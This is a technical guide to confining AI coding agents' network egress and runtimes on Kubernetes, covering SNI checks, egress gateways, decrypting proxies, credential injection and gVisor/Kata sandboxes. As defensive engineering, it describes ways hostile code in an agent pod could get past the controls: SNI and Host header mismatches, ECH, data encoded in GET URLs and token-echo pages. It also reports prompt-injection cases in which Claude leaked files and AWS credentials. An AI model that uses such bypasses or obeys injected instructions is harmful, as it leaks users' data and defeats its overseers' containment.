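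The client still writes the SNI and can put any hostname in it. Suppose a script in the agent pod connects to an attacker's server at 203.0.113.7 and puts "pypi.org" in the handshake. A filter that checks the SNI and then forwards the packets to their original address would let the connection through. Istio's gateway ignores that address, looks up pypi.org itself and connects to PyPI, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The Cilium rule above also blocks the connection, because 203.0.113.7 isn't one of the allowed host's addresses.

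Neither stops a script that gives an allowed name in the SNI and a different one in the encrypted Host header. If both sites are on the same content delivery network, the network's server may respond with content from the second site. Some networks reject such mismatched requests, but the cluster's operator cannot control whether they do.

| What code in the pod tries | FQDN rule alone | Cilium FQDN rule with `serverNames` | Istio gateway that routes on SNI |
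|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted site on an allowed address, named in the SNI | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| Allowed name in the SNI, attacker's address | Refused | Refused | Goes to the real site |
| Allowed name in the SNI, another site in the encrypted Host header | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The ambient configuration above may behave differently in the first row. In that configuration, the mesh gives each registered host a stand-in address in the range 240.240.0.0/16 and answers the pod's DNS lookups with it, which Istio has done by default since version 1.29. ztunnel can identify the host the program looked up from the stand-in address, even when two hosts share a real address. But the example doesn't check that this host matches the SNI. A script could look up api.anthropic.com, connect to the stand-in address and send claude.ai as the SNI, and the gateway would probably forward the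 handshake unchanged to the shared address.

An operator can test for this from inside the agent pod:

```
openssl s_client -connect api.anthropic.com:443 -servername claude.ai
```

If the connection succeeds and the server returns a certificate for claude.ai, nothing on the path checked the SNI. Istio's authorization policies have a `connection.sni` condition that may add this check, and running the same command will show whether it works on a waypoint.

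### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the real hostname. The client gets a public key for the site through DNS and uses it to encrypt its true opening message. It then puts the result inside an outer message whose SNI holds a cover name, typically one that belongs to the content delivery network and is the same for all its customers.

Under an allowlist, ECH usually causes an outage. If pip used ECH to reach an allowed host, the proxy would find the cover name, which isn't on the list, and refuse the connection. Adding the cover name to the list could admit every site that uses it. It is better to configure the cluster's DNS service to withhold HTTPS records, which carry the ECH keys, so that ordinary clients send the real name unencrypted.

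Hostile code can bring its own Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) key and put an allowed name in the unencrypted outer message. This works only if the server that receives the connection can decrypt the inner message. A gateway that does its own DNS lookup always connects to the allowed host's addresses, so the code can reach only the network that serves that host. A false Host header already gives it much the same reach. ECH weakens a blocklist far more, because a connection to a forbidden site can show an outer name that isn't on the list.

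### Making the gateway the only way out

The main objection to using a mesh for this purpose is that, according to Istio's own documentation, Istio cannot securely force all outbound traffic through the gateway. The mesh intercepts traffic in or around the pod, and code in a pod with a sidecar may be able to remove the redirection rules or replace the proxy. The documentation describes the `REGISTRY_ONLY` setting as best-effort and says it is commonly mistaken for a security policy. Ambient mode makes tampering harder, but a pod can still opt out of the mesh, so an agent with permission to create pods could start one whose traffic ztunnel doesn't intercept.

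In *Securing Istio*, Song describes how researchers at the security firm Wiz ran their own code on SAP AI Core, a platform for training models, and gained access to customers' private files and cloud credentials. *Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core* attributes this partly to the mistaken assumption that sidecars act as an egress firewall.

A NetworkPolicy, which the network plugin enforces outside the pod, can stop pods from bypassing the egress gateway. In Istio's example, a pod without a sidecar first fetches a CNN page directly. After a policy is applied that permits traffic only to DNS, the gateway and Istio's control plane, the same request times out. Once the pod has a sidecar, the request succeeds through the gateway.

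The control plane is on that list because a sidecar fetches its configuration and certificates over the pod's own network. The agent's code can therefore reach it too. Until version 1.31, any client that could connect to the control plane's configuration port could read Istio settings from every namespace. In ambient mode ztunnel does the fetching, so the agent pod needs only DNS and the gateway. The `deny-all-but-dns` policy already covers DNS, and this one adds the gateway:

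```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-egress-gateway
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: istio-egress
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          gateway.networking.k8s.io/gateway-name: egress-gateway
    ports:
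    - protocol: TCP
      port: 15008
```

Port 15008 is where the gateway accepts encrypted tunnels from ztunnel.

Suppose pip looks up pypi.org with both policies in place. It gets a stand-in address, say 240.240.0.3, and connects to it on port 443. ztunnel intercepts the connection, maps the address back to pypi.org and opens a tunnel to the gateway, using the certificate of the agent's service account. The network plugin allows this traffic because it goes from the agent pod to port 15008 on the gateway. The gateway checks the service account, looks up PyPI's real address and connects. Pip then completes its TLS handshake with PyPI and checks PyPI's certificate as usual.

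Now a script in the same pod tries to upload the repository to an unlisted host. The DNS lookup returns the host's real address, 203.0.113.50, because the host has no ServiceEntry. ztunnel finds no match in its registry and passes the connection on unchanged. No NetworkPolicy allows that address, so the network plugin drops the packet and the script eventually times out. The gateway does not log the attempt, so the operator has to collect refusals from the network plugin or from ztunnel. The lookup still left the cluster, so DNS tunnelling needs a separate limit in CoreDNS.

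The gateway's own pods need outbound access, and the earlier rule that allows all addresses except the internal ranges suits them well. It stops the gateway from reaching the metadata endpoint if a registered name ever resolves there. If the gateway runs on dedicated nodes with their own public addresses, a firewall at the edge of the network can also drop traffic from any other node. When an operator tightens a NetworkPolicy, Istio's proxies may keep existing connections open until someone restarts the proxies.

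### Linkerd

Linkerd describes outside destinations with an EgressNetwork object. According to Linkerd's *Egress network*, the object's `trafficPolicy` field is either `Allow` or `Deny`, and under `Deny` the proxy refuses any connection that no route covers. HTTP and TLS have separate route types, so in the example in Linkerd's *Managing egress traffic*, a client that may fetch httpbin.org over plain HTTP can't fetch it over HTTPS until the operator adds a TLSRoute with the same hostname. Linkerd's proxy matches TLS traffic on the SNI, as Istio's does.

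Linkerd enforces its egress rules in the sidecar and needs no separate gateway. This is convenient for ordinary applications but a poor fit for an agent pod. If the sidecar connects to the internet itself, the pod's NetworkPolicy has to permit those connections, and the agent's code can then make them too. Linkerd's *Egress* warns that no mesh can give a strong guarantee about outbound traffic by itself. An operator who wants to confine an agent with Linkerd should add a gateway in another pod and allow the agent's pod to connect only to that gateway.

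### What a mesh costs

Good figures on overhead are scarce. *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* estimates that a proxy sidecar uses 30 to 80 MB of memory and 0.005 to 0.01 of a CPU core per pod, but cites no measurements. At that rate, sidecars for 200 agent pods would use 6 to 16 GB of memory. Ambient mode replaces them with one ztunnel per node and a few gateway pods.

In Ambient Mesh's logs, one request to httpbin.org took 616 milliseconds directly and another took 404 milliseconds through the gateway. Since a gateway adds delay, the faster time mainly shows that the remote site's response time varies by more than the gateway adds. The extra delay is unlikely to matter for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a model.

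Running the mesh is the larger burden. According to Istio's notes for version 1.31, upgrading to 1.30 could break TLS passthrough on clusters with outdated definitions for the Gateway API (a set of standard Kubernetes routing objects), and the log message explaining why was easy to miss. With a NetworkPolicy in place, a fault like this blocks the agent's outbound traffic rather than letting it through unchecked, but someone still has to find the cause. Fox's comparison calls both Istio and Cilium "overpowered" for egress control, and the GKE write-up advises its own two-agent team against installing Istio just for a gateway, when about 80 lines of configuration would run Envoy alone.

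A company that already runs Istio can add an egress gateway for its agents with little extra work, and gets rules per service account and a central log. On a cluster with Cilium, `toFQDNs` and `serverNames` can also distinguish hostnames that share an IP address, and Cilium enforces these rules outside the pod from the start. A team with neither should compare the mesh with a standalone egress proxy, which needs the same NetworkPolicy and can also inspect requests if it decrypts TLS.

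## Proxies that read the request and hold the credentials

Name and address rules control which hosts an agent pod can reach, but they don't limit what it sends to those hosts. Many hosts on a typical allowlist accept uploads from anyone with an account.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack through this gap in Claude Cowork, a desktop product in which Claude works on a folder of the user's files and runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without the model. An outside party reported that a file in the folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The egress proxy allowed the upload to the attacker's account because the hostname was on the allowlist.

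The coding agent has the same host on its list, so a bug report that contains a key could cause the same leak. The agent's list also includes github.com, which Docker names as a possible channel for data theft. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the host offers.

To allow a clone but refuse a push, or allow a model call but refuse a file upload, a filter has to read the HTTP request. An egress proxy can do this if it decrypts TLS.

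### How a proxy decrypts HTTPS

Most deployments point programs at the proxy with environment variables. If `HTTPS_PROXY` is set, pip connects to the proxy instead of looking up pypi.org itself, and sends `CONNECT pypi.org:443` to request a tunnel to that host. A proxy that filters only by hostname checks the name, connects to PyPI and copies encrypted bytes in both directions.

A decrypting proxy also replies that the tunnel is open, but then completes the TLS handshake itself, using a certificate for pypi.org that it has just created. Pip accepts the certificate because the operator has installed the proxy's certificate authority in the pod. The proxy can now read `GET /simple/requests/` and compare the host, method and path with its rules. If a rule allows the request, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real pypi.org and forwards the request.

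The other method is transparent redirection, in which the network diverts the traffic and programs need no proxy settings. Freestyle, which hosts sandboxes, describes doing this with mitmproxy, an open-source decrypting proxy. The sandbox's default route leads to a second machine, whose firewall redirects TCP ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy. The firewall rejects UDP port 443, so programs that try HTTP/3 fall back to TCP. Programs still have to accept the proxy's certificates.

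Code in the pod can ignore proxy variables, so the operator also needs a NetworkPolicy, like the one for the mesh gateway, that allows connections only to the proxy.

When proxy variables are set, the proxy looks up outside names instead of the pod. The operator can put the proxy's address in the pod's `hostAliases` field, which Kubernetes writes to `/etc/hosts`, and remove the DNS exception from the NetworkPolicy. This stops DNS tunnelling from the pod, even on GKE, whose domain rules don't restrict lookups.

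The certificate authority's private key must stay outside the pod, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to every program that trusts the authority. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, each sandbox gets its own authority, and the key stays in a process outside the sandbox. A leaked key would therefore affect only one sandbox.

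Decryption also lets the proxy compare the SNI with the Host header and refuse requests in which they differ, which an SNI check alone cannot do.

### Hawk's rules for clones, pushes and downloads

Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, makes model calls from a trusted program called the runner, which is separate from the sandbox where the agent's tools run. The sandbox therefore doesn't need the model API or its key, and the coding agent's list shrinks to three hosts. In Hawk's strict mode, the sandbox normally reaches those hosts through a decrypting proxy. Hawk runs one such proxy outside the sandbox for each sample (a single run of a task).

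A configuration for the coding agent could look like this:

```yaml
isolation:
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
  allow_requests:
  - host: github.com
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths:
    - "/example-org/*/info/refs"
    - "/example-org/*/git-upload-pack"
```

The proxy tries the `allow_requests` rules in order, and the first match decides the request. If no rule matches, it checks `allow_domains`. For hosts listed there, it allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests with at most one byte of body. That is enough for `pip install`, which only downloads.

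A clone also needs POST requests, which git uses to request the repository's data. Hawk makes an exception for these on github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, so adding github.com to `allow_domains` would allow clones but not pushes. However, it would also let the agent read every public page on GitHub, including any written by an attacker. The explicit rule limits the agent to one organisation's repositories.

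| Request from the sandbox | Result |
|---|---|
| `GET pypi.org/simple/requests/` | Allowed |
| `GET github.com/example-org/app/info/refs` | Allowed, as the first step of a clone or a push |
| `POST github.com/example-org/app/git-upload-pack` | Allowed, so the clone works |
| `POST github.com/example-org/app/git-receive-pack` | Refused, so the push fails |
| `GET github.com/stranger/tool/info/refs` | Refused |
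| `GET pypi.org/simple/` followed by encoded data | Allowed |

METR acknowledges the limit in the last row in its documentation. Restricting the method doesn't restrict what a path, query or header can carry, or what the host does when it receives a GET. Many servers accept URLs of several thousand characters. A script could encode a 1 MB archive in base64, which turns three bytes into four characters, and send it in about 220 requests of 6,000 characters each. Those requests would end up in PyPI's logs, which an attacker normally can't read. The risk is greater on a host that shows its customers who requested what, or where a GET can change something.

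Hawk also has to handle requests that the proxy would allow but the server would interpret differently. Some servers take the method from a header such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override`, so a GET could act as a DELETE. The proxy removes such headers. It also rewrites each path into a standard form before matching and forwarding it. For example, it turns `//` into `/` and resolves `..`. This prevents the kind of bypass that Istio's documentation describes with `/data//secret`.

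A proxy usually has wider network access than the pod it serves, so an agent might try to reach internal systems through it. Hawk's proxy refuses to connect if a name resolves to a private, loopback or link-local address. This stops the agent from reaching the metadata endpoint even if the owner of an allowed domain points a DNS record there. The same check also blocks access to a company package mirror at a private address.

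Hostnames in Hawk's `isolation` settings must be exact, and finding the right ones takes some trial and error. A download from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also needs `us.aws.cdn.hf.co` and `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`, and listing `hf.co` covers neither. The proxy's log helps with this, as it records the method, host, path, status code and matching rule for each request it forwards. It also records refused requests, up to a limit. METR cautions that the log can lose entries, and `hawk logs` doesn't show the proxy's log, so an operator has to get it from the archive of pod logs.

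### Adding the credential after the request leaves the pod

Any script the model writes can read a secret in the pod's environment or files. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt included a step to read the user's AWS credentials and post them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Defences in the model did little because the instruction came from the user.

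Credential injection keeps the secret out of the agent's reach. The program in the pod sends its request without a valid credential, and the proxy adds one before forwarding it. In Hawk, a rule for cloning a private GitLab repository could be:

```yaml
  - host: gitlab.com
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths:
    - "/example-org/app.git/info/refs"
    - "/example-org/app.git/git-upload-pack"
    credential: GITLAB_CLONE
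    credential_scheme: basic
```

`GITLAB_CLONE` is a secret stored with the runner. It contains `oauth2:` followed by a token with read-only access to repositories. The proxy encodes it in the `Authorization` header, replacing any value that the sandbox sent. It also removes cookies from the request and the response.

Some servers have pages, usually for debugging, that return the headers they received. If the proxy's rule for adding a token covers such a page, the agent can request the page and read the token in the reply. METR therefore advises operators to list the paths on which the credential may be used.

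Listing the paths that should not get the credential is less safe. Suppose one rule allows `/api/open/*` without the credential, and a later rule adds the credential to everything else under `/api/`. Hawk's paths are case-sensitive, so a request for `/api/OPEN/x` doesn't match the first rule, and the second rule adds the credential. If the server ignores case, it may treat the request as one for `/api/open/x`, so the token reaches a path the operator meant to exclude.

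Injection also doesn't guarantee that a request uses the operator's account. Hawk replaces the `Authorization` header, but the agent can send a key in another header or in the query. Anthropic's API accepts keys in the `x-api-key` header, so replacing `Authorization` alone wouldn't have stopped the upload from Cowork. A path rule that allowed model calls but not file uploads would have stopped it. Path rules can also block a stranger's repository on GitHub, where the path includes the repository's owner, but they can't block a stranger's account on Anthropic's API, where only the key identifies the account.

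Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy that decrypts each request and forwards it to the API only if it carries the session token issued to the virtual machine that sent it. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Some agents do need to push. Method and path rules can limit pushes to one repository but not to one branch, because the branch name is in the request body. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the git proxy that Claude Code on the web uses. The git client in the sandbox logs in with a limited credential that only this proxy accepts. The proxy checks that the push goes to the configured branch, then attaches the real GitHub token.

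While it runs, a hijacked agent can still use an injected credential for anything the proxy's rule allows, so both the token and the rule should be narrow. Anthropic lets administrators of Claude in Slack limit a credential to one host, one path prefix or read-only methods. A request that matches only the general allowlist goes out without a credential, and the proxy blocks a request that matches nothing.

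Many programs won't start without a key. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes a workaround in which the sandbox has a placeholder and a proxy on the node replaces it with the real credential in outbound requests.

### Cloudflare's handlers

Cloudflare runs sandboxes on its own platform and lets customers write the proxy's rules as JavaScript functions. These outbound handlers run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. They aren't available for an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, but they make a useful comparison with Hawk's fixed rule format. This handler would let the coding agent clone from github.com but not push:

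```js
CodingAgent.outboundByHost = {
  "github.com": async (request) => {
    const path = new URL(request.url).pathname;
    const isClone = request.method === "POST"
      && path.endsWith("/git-upload-pack");
    if (request.method === "GET" || isClone) {
      return fetch(request);
    }
    return new Response("Refused", { status: 403 });
  },
};
```

The function receives each request to github.com. It forwards GET requests and the POST requests that a clone needs, and returns an error for everything else. A simpler example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* allows only GET requests, which would break `git clone`.

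A handler can apply any check that a programmer can write, including a check of the request body, but the customer has to set it up correctly. Cloudflare's `Container` class allows internet access by default and doesn't send HTTPS through handlers unless the customer sets `interceptHttps = true`. Without that setting, the function above would never run for an ordinary clone over HTTPS. The `Sandbox` class turns the setting on by default, according to a preview of Cloudflare's documentation.

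Handlers receive traffic only on ports 80 and 443. Setting `enableInternet = false` blocks all other ports and restricts DNS to Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare presents the DNS restriction as protection against data theft, but DNS tunnelling is still possible if those servers resolve arbitrary names.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) also argues for rules that change during a run. A sandbox can install its packages and then lose network access before the agent starts work. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows a similar order. According to *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent has none unless the user turns it on. A malicious package could still send data out during setup.

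Codex users who turn on internet access can choose which domains to allow and limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report whose script posts the latest commit to httpbin.org. The method limit would block that POST even if the user had allowed every domain, but a modified script could send the same text in the URL of a GET request. The preset list of about 70 domains includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, so the method limit is worth using with that list.

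### Programs that fail behind the proxy

Some programs ignore proxy variables. METR lists ssh and Java clients among those that can't reach a named host through Hawk's proxy. Node.js reads the variables only starting with versions 22.21 and 24.5. The `wget` in Alpine images can't fetch HTTPS pages through the proxy, but `curl` can. Transparent redirection avoids some of these failures, though ssh would still need its own rule because it doesn't use HTTP.

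Certificates cause other failures. A program that pins a certificate accepts only the one it expects from the site, so it rejects the proxy's substitute. Browsers often keep their own list of trusted authorities, so they may reject the substitute too. A site that asks for a client certificate can't get it from the pod, because the pod's TLS connection ends at the proxy. An operator can exempt such hosts from decryption if the proxy supports this, but the proxy then can't apply path rules or add credentials for them.

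Installing the proxy's certificate authority can also break connections inside the cluster. Hawk points Python's `requests` library at a file that contains only the proxy's authority. The library then rejects internal services whose certificates come from the company's own authority, so the task has to specify the original file for those connections.

Hawk's proxy supports only HTTP/1.1, so programs that need WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC don't work through it. The proxy handles up to 128 connections at once and closes any others without a reply, so a tool that downloads hundreds of files in parallel may fail with errors that don't indicate it reached a limit.

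### Trusting and running the proxy

Freestyle warns that a decrypting proxy handles passwords, cookies and request bodies in plain text. If it also injects credentials, it holds the real tokens too. The proxy has to process whatever the agent pod sends, so a bug could expose every secret it uses. It must also check each website's certificate carefully, because the programs behind it no longer can.

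Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products was dependable but its custom allowlist proxy failed, which is a good reason to use existing software where possible. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes one option for its Hermes agent. The integration sets the proxy variables and installs the certificate authority automatically when the agent runs in Docker. The proxy keeps its configuration in memory, so adding a host requires restarting the proxy.

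If the proxy stops and the NetworkPolicy allows no other route, the agent stays confined but loses outside access. Hawk runs one proxy per sample, which should limit such a failure to a single run. A team that shares one proxy among many agents needs several copies of it, and a bug in the shared rules affects every agent.

### Filters inside the pod

Some agent platforms filter network access inside the pod instead. kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime (`srt`), which restricts individual commands. According to kagent's *Agent Sandbox*, the operator lists `allowedDomains` in the agent's definition, and kagent writes them to a settings file in the pod. The agent's `bash` tool runs each command through `srt`.

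On Linux, `srt` uses bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool, to put the command in its own network namespace. The command can reach the network only through a relay to a proxy, which checks the requested hostname. In kagent's test, which allows only api.github.com, `curl` can fetch a page from that host, but the proxy rejects a request to example.com with a 403 error.

This approach is easy to set up because it doesn't need a certificate authority or a change to the cluster's network. But according to Anthropic, the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt TLS, so it can't distinguish a Git clone from a push. kagent also leaves file reads unrestricted by default, so a command may be able to read secrets stored elsewhere in the container.

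A process-level filter covers only the commands that the platform sends through it. Anthropic documents that in Claude Code, which uses the same runtime, hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give the model extra tools) run outside the sandbox. The `allowedDomains` setting also doesn't restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. GitLab uses `srt` for its own agents, and according to its *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox applies automatically when the container image has `srt` installed. An operator who changes the image should therefore check that the filter still works.

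Before version 0.0.16, the runtime also had a bug that kept it from properly enforcing the network sandbox if the policy listed no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. An operator who wanted to block everything could have left the network open. In containers, bubblewrap may lack the permissions it needs. A third-party Python version has a weaker mode for Docker, but PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* warns that this mode considerably reduces security.

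Even when `srt` works as intended, it has the same weakness as Linkerd's sidecar. The pod's network policy must allow the proxy's connections, so code that escapes `srt` can make them too. If `srt` is used alone, without a network policy, code that escapes it has unrestricted egress.

For a coding agent on Kubernetes, a proxy outside the pod should enforce the main limits, because code in the pod can't tamper with it. In its fix for Cowork, Anthropic put that decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a proxy outside the pod could make the same check if it had the pod's session token. `srt` can add a narrower list for particular commands, such as a test run that needs no network.

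## RuntimeClass and the boundary around the agent's code

An ordinary container shares the node's kernel, which also enforces most of the network rules described so far. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, warns that code can escape such a container through a single kernel vulnerability.

A script that escapes and becomes root on the node can delete the filters, send packets from the node's own address and read the secrets of other pods there. A separate egress proxy no longer confines the script, because the rule that forced traffic through the proxy was on the node. Only controls outside the node still apply, such as a cloud firewall that restricts where the node can connect.

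The container runtime, the program that starts a pod's containers, determines how much of the node's kernel the agent's code can reach.

### How a pod gets its runtime

A RuntimeClass is a cluster-wide object that links a name to a runtime on the nodes. The first object below defines a class for gVisor, and the second is a pod that requests it:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
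metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    example.com/runtime: gvisor
  tolerations:
  - key: example.com/runtime
    operator: Equal
    value: gvisor
    effect: NoSchedule
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
  labels:
    app: agent
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  containers:
  - name: tools
    image: registry.example.com/coding-agent:1
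```

When the pod is created, Kubernetes merges the class's scheduling rules into it. The node selector limits the pod to nodes with the gVisor label. The toleration lets it run on nodes with a matching taint, a mark that keeps away pods without that toleration. If the pod's own node selector conflicts with the class's, Kubernetes rejects the pod.

The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs on each node, then calls the node's container manager to start the pod with the handler `runsc`, gVisor's runtime program. The handler has to match an entry in the container manager's configuration file, which is `/etc/containerd/config.toml` for containerd.

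Without the `scheduling` section, Kubernetes assumes that every node supports the class. If it schedules the pod on a node that lacks the handler, the pod enters the Failed phase, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*. gVisor's *FAQ* lists the error as `RuntimeHandler "runsc" not supported`. This failure is inconvenient but safe, because the agent's code never runs.

Leaving out `runtimeClassName` is more dangerous because the pod starts normally. Administrators can set a default StorageClass in Kubernetes but not a default RuntimeClass, so a pod without the field runs under the node's ordinary runtime, usually runc.

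METR describes how a pod can end up running without gVisor in Hawk at its standard isolation level. Hawk's default sandbox specifies gVisor, but if a task's author defines the service without specifying a runtime, the pod runs under runc unless the operator has changed the deployment's default. An author could therefore lose the gVisor boundary by adding a few unrelated lines to a task. Setting `runtime_class` for the whole evaluation prevents this because it overrides the task's choice. On other clusters, an admission rule can reject agent pods that lack an approved class.

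This command lists the class that each agent pod requested:

```
kubectl get pods -n agents \
  -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,RUNTIME:.spec.runtimeClassName
```

The RuntimeClass name doesn't prove which runtime started the pod, since anyone who can replace the `gvisor` object could point it at runc. Kubernetes recommends that only cluster administrators have write access to these objects. The operator can also run `uname -r` in the pod and compare the result with the node's kernel version. Under gVisor or Kata Containers, the two normally differ.

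### Between the code and the host kernel

A program uses system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Many kernel exploits consist of an unusual sequence of these calls. The three runtimes differ mainly in what handles the calls.

Under runc, the node's kernel handles the container's system calls directly. Linux namespaces limit which files, processes and network interfaces the container can use, and a seccomp filter blocks some system calls. But the same kernel enforces these limits, so the gVisor project describes the workload as one system call away from compromising the host. runc is adequate for code the operator trusts, but an agent pod runs code that nobody has reviewed.

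gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process and has its own version of each system call it supports. It never passes a program's call straight to the host. Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux flaw, let a program take over kernel memory by making particular calls from several threads at once. Under gVisor those calls reach the Sentry's separate code, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

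An attacker who finds a bug in the Sentry still has to break out of it. The Sentry can make only a short list of host system calls and can't create new sockets on the host, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. It also can't open host files unless the directfs setting is on. Edera, which sells a competing runtime, reports that current versions of gVisor turn directfs on by default to speed up file access. gVisor still relies on the host kernel to carry out the permitted calls and to limit each pod's CPU and memory.

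Kata Containers starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Code that takes over this guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the node, it must also exploit either the hypervisor, which separates virtual machines, or the virtual machine monitor, which provides the guest's virtual devices. Kata can use several hypervisors and monitors. Google uses Cloud Hypervisor, Microsoft uses Hyper-V, and AWS Labs plans to offer Firecracker, a monitor that emulates very few devices.

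| | runc | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | The node's kernel | The Sentry | A guest kernel in a virtual machine |
| What an escape usually requires | One flaw in the node's kernel | A flaw in the Sentry and a way past its limits on the host | A flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device, often after taking over the guest kernel |
| What the operator still trusts | The node's kernel | The Sentry, the host kernel and the processor | The hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor, any host kernel code they use, and the processor |
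| Main practical limit | Weak boundary | Some programs need system calls it lacks | Nodes must support virtualisation |

gVisor's developers dispute that a virtual machine is automatically safer, because the code that emulates its devices can be more complex than a simple system call. They have a product to defend, but the point is fair, and it is a good reason to prefer a monitor with few devices.

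Kata with Firecracker doesn't fully protect against hardware side channels, which leak data through shared parts of a processor, although AWS Labs lists them among the threats it would protect against. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the counterexample of L1TF, a processor flaw that lets a program in one virtual machine attack another virtual machine on the same core. gVisor doesn't generally stop such attacks either. Operators need current firmware with either runtime, and may want separate machines for customers who mustn't share a processor.

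The choice between gVisor and Kata for the coding agent may depend on compatibility. An agent that builds packages from source runs compilers and other tools that may depend on unusual system calls, so the operator should try the repository's full test suite under gVisor first. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends Kata microVMs for agents that run code without supervision and for programs that need the full Linux kernel. On GKE, a container with root privileges can run in a microVM because it gets root only in the guest. GPU work on GKE requires gVisor because the microVMs don't support GPUs.

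Hosted agent platforms generally use microVMs, according to *Tide* (2026), a paper on their memory use. These platforms put the harness, the program that calls the model, in the same virtual machine as the tools. The virtual machine boundary then protects customers from each other, but not the harness's credentials from the model's code. Hawk avoids this exposure by using a separate runner.

### Start-up time, speed and density

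Published start-up times vary with what the tester counted:

| Runtime | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Docker with runc | 0.57 s | Not given |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | Under 0.2 s |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | About 1 to 2 s |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | Not given |

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) tested Kata with the KVM hypervisor and the Dragonball virtual machine monitor. The paper presents Edera's own runtime, so the comparison is not independent, but its figure for Kata agrees with Google's. Google gives no test conditions. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on the Firecracker monitor, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The 2.4-second figure may be higher because it also includes preparing and starting a container.

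These delays are short for an agent that works for several minutes, but they matter more if a platform creates a new pod for every command. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox, argues that containers and microVMs can add too much overhead for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds.

Starting a new node adds far more delay than the runtime does. AWS Labs gives 60 to 90 seconds for the first gVisor pod on a node, which probably includes the time to start the machine and install gVisor. Keeping a spare node ready avoids most of this wait. Keeping a pool of running pods also avoids the wait for Kata to boot.

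gVisor's network stack added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection in a healthcare company's Kubernetes deployment, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026). The model calls there took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice. Even 100 connections in a row, as in a large package install, would add at most half a second.

gVisor slows programs more when they make many system calls. Edera cites a 2019 study in which calls under gVisor took 2 to 11 times as long as on ordinary Linux, but gVisor has changed a lot since then. Google recommends microVMs for programs that make large numbers of small reads and writes, which can include `git` and package managers. Kata can also slow programs down. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), an nginx web server had lower throughput under Kata than under runc at almost every file size. A coding agent mostly downloads files rather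 than serving them, so that result is only a rough guide. Timing a clone, an install and a test run under each runtime would be more useful.

Kata's largest overhead is probably memory. Google counts a fixed 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a CPU core for each microVM. For 200 agent pods, that is about 25 GiB and 50 cores before any agent starts work. These figures can go in the RuntimeClass's `overhead` field so that the scheduler doesn't put too many pods on one node.

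An agent's memory use lowers density further. *ParaCell* (2026) measured Claude Code's memory once a second while it worked on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and found sudden, short peaks. A virtual machine needs enough memory for those peaks, and the host can't easily reclaim it afterwards. *ParaCell*, which proposes an alternative runtime, concludes that it is hard to resize containers like Kata quickly without leaving a lot of memory unused. On Azure, the kubelet sizes the virtual machine from the containers' resource requests and limits, so a limit set too low can kill the agent during a build.

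### An isolated pod on an open network

None of these runtimes has a list of permitted hostnames. A program under gVisor can make network connections as it could in a standard container, and a Kata pod normally has a network interface too. *Sandlock* notes that containers, microVMs and gVisor also have no built-in control over HTTP methods or paths. Even an agent that cannot escape its sandbox can therefore upload the repository to any server the network allows.

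An example from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that adds objects for agent workloads, has this weakness. Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS* gives each user's agent its own virtual machine and a network policy with these outbound rules:

```yaml
  egress:
  - ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
  - ports:
    - protocol: TCP
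      port: 443
```

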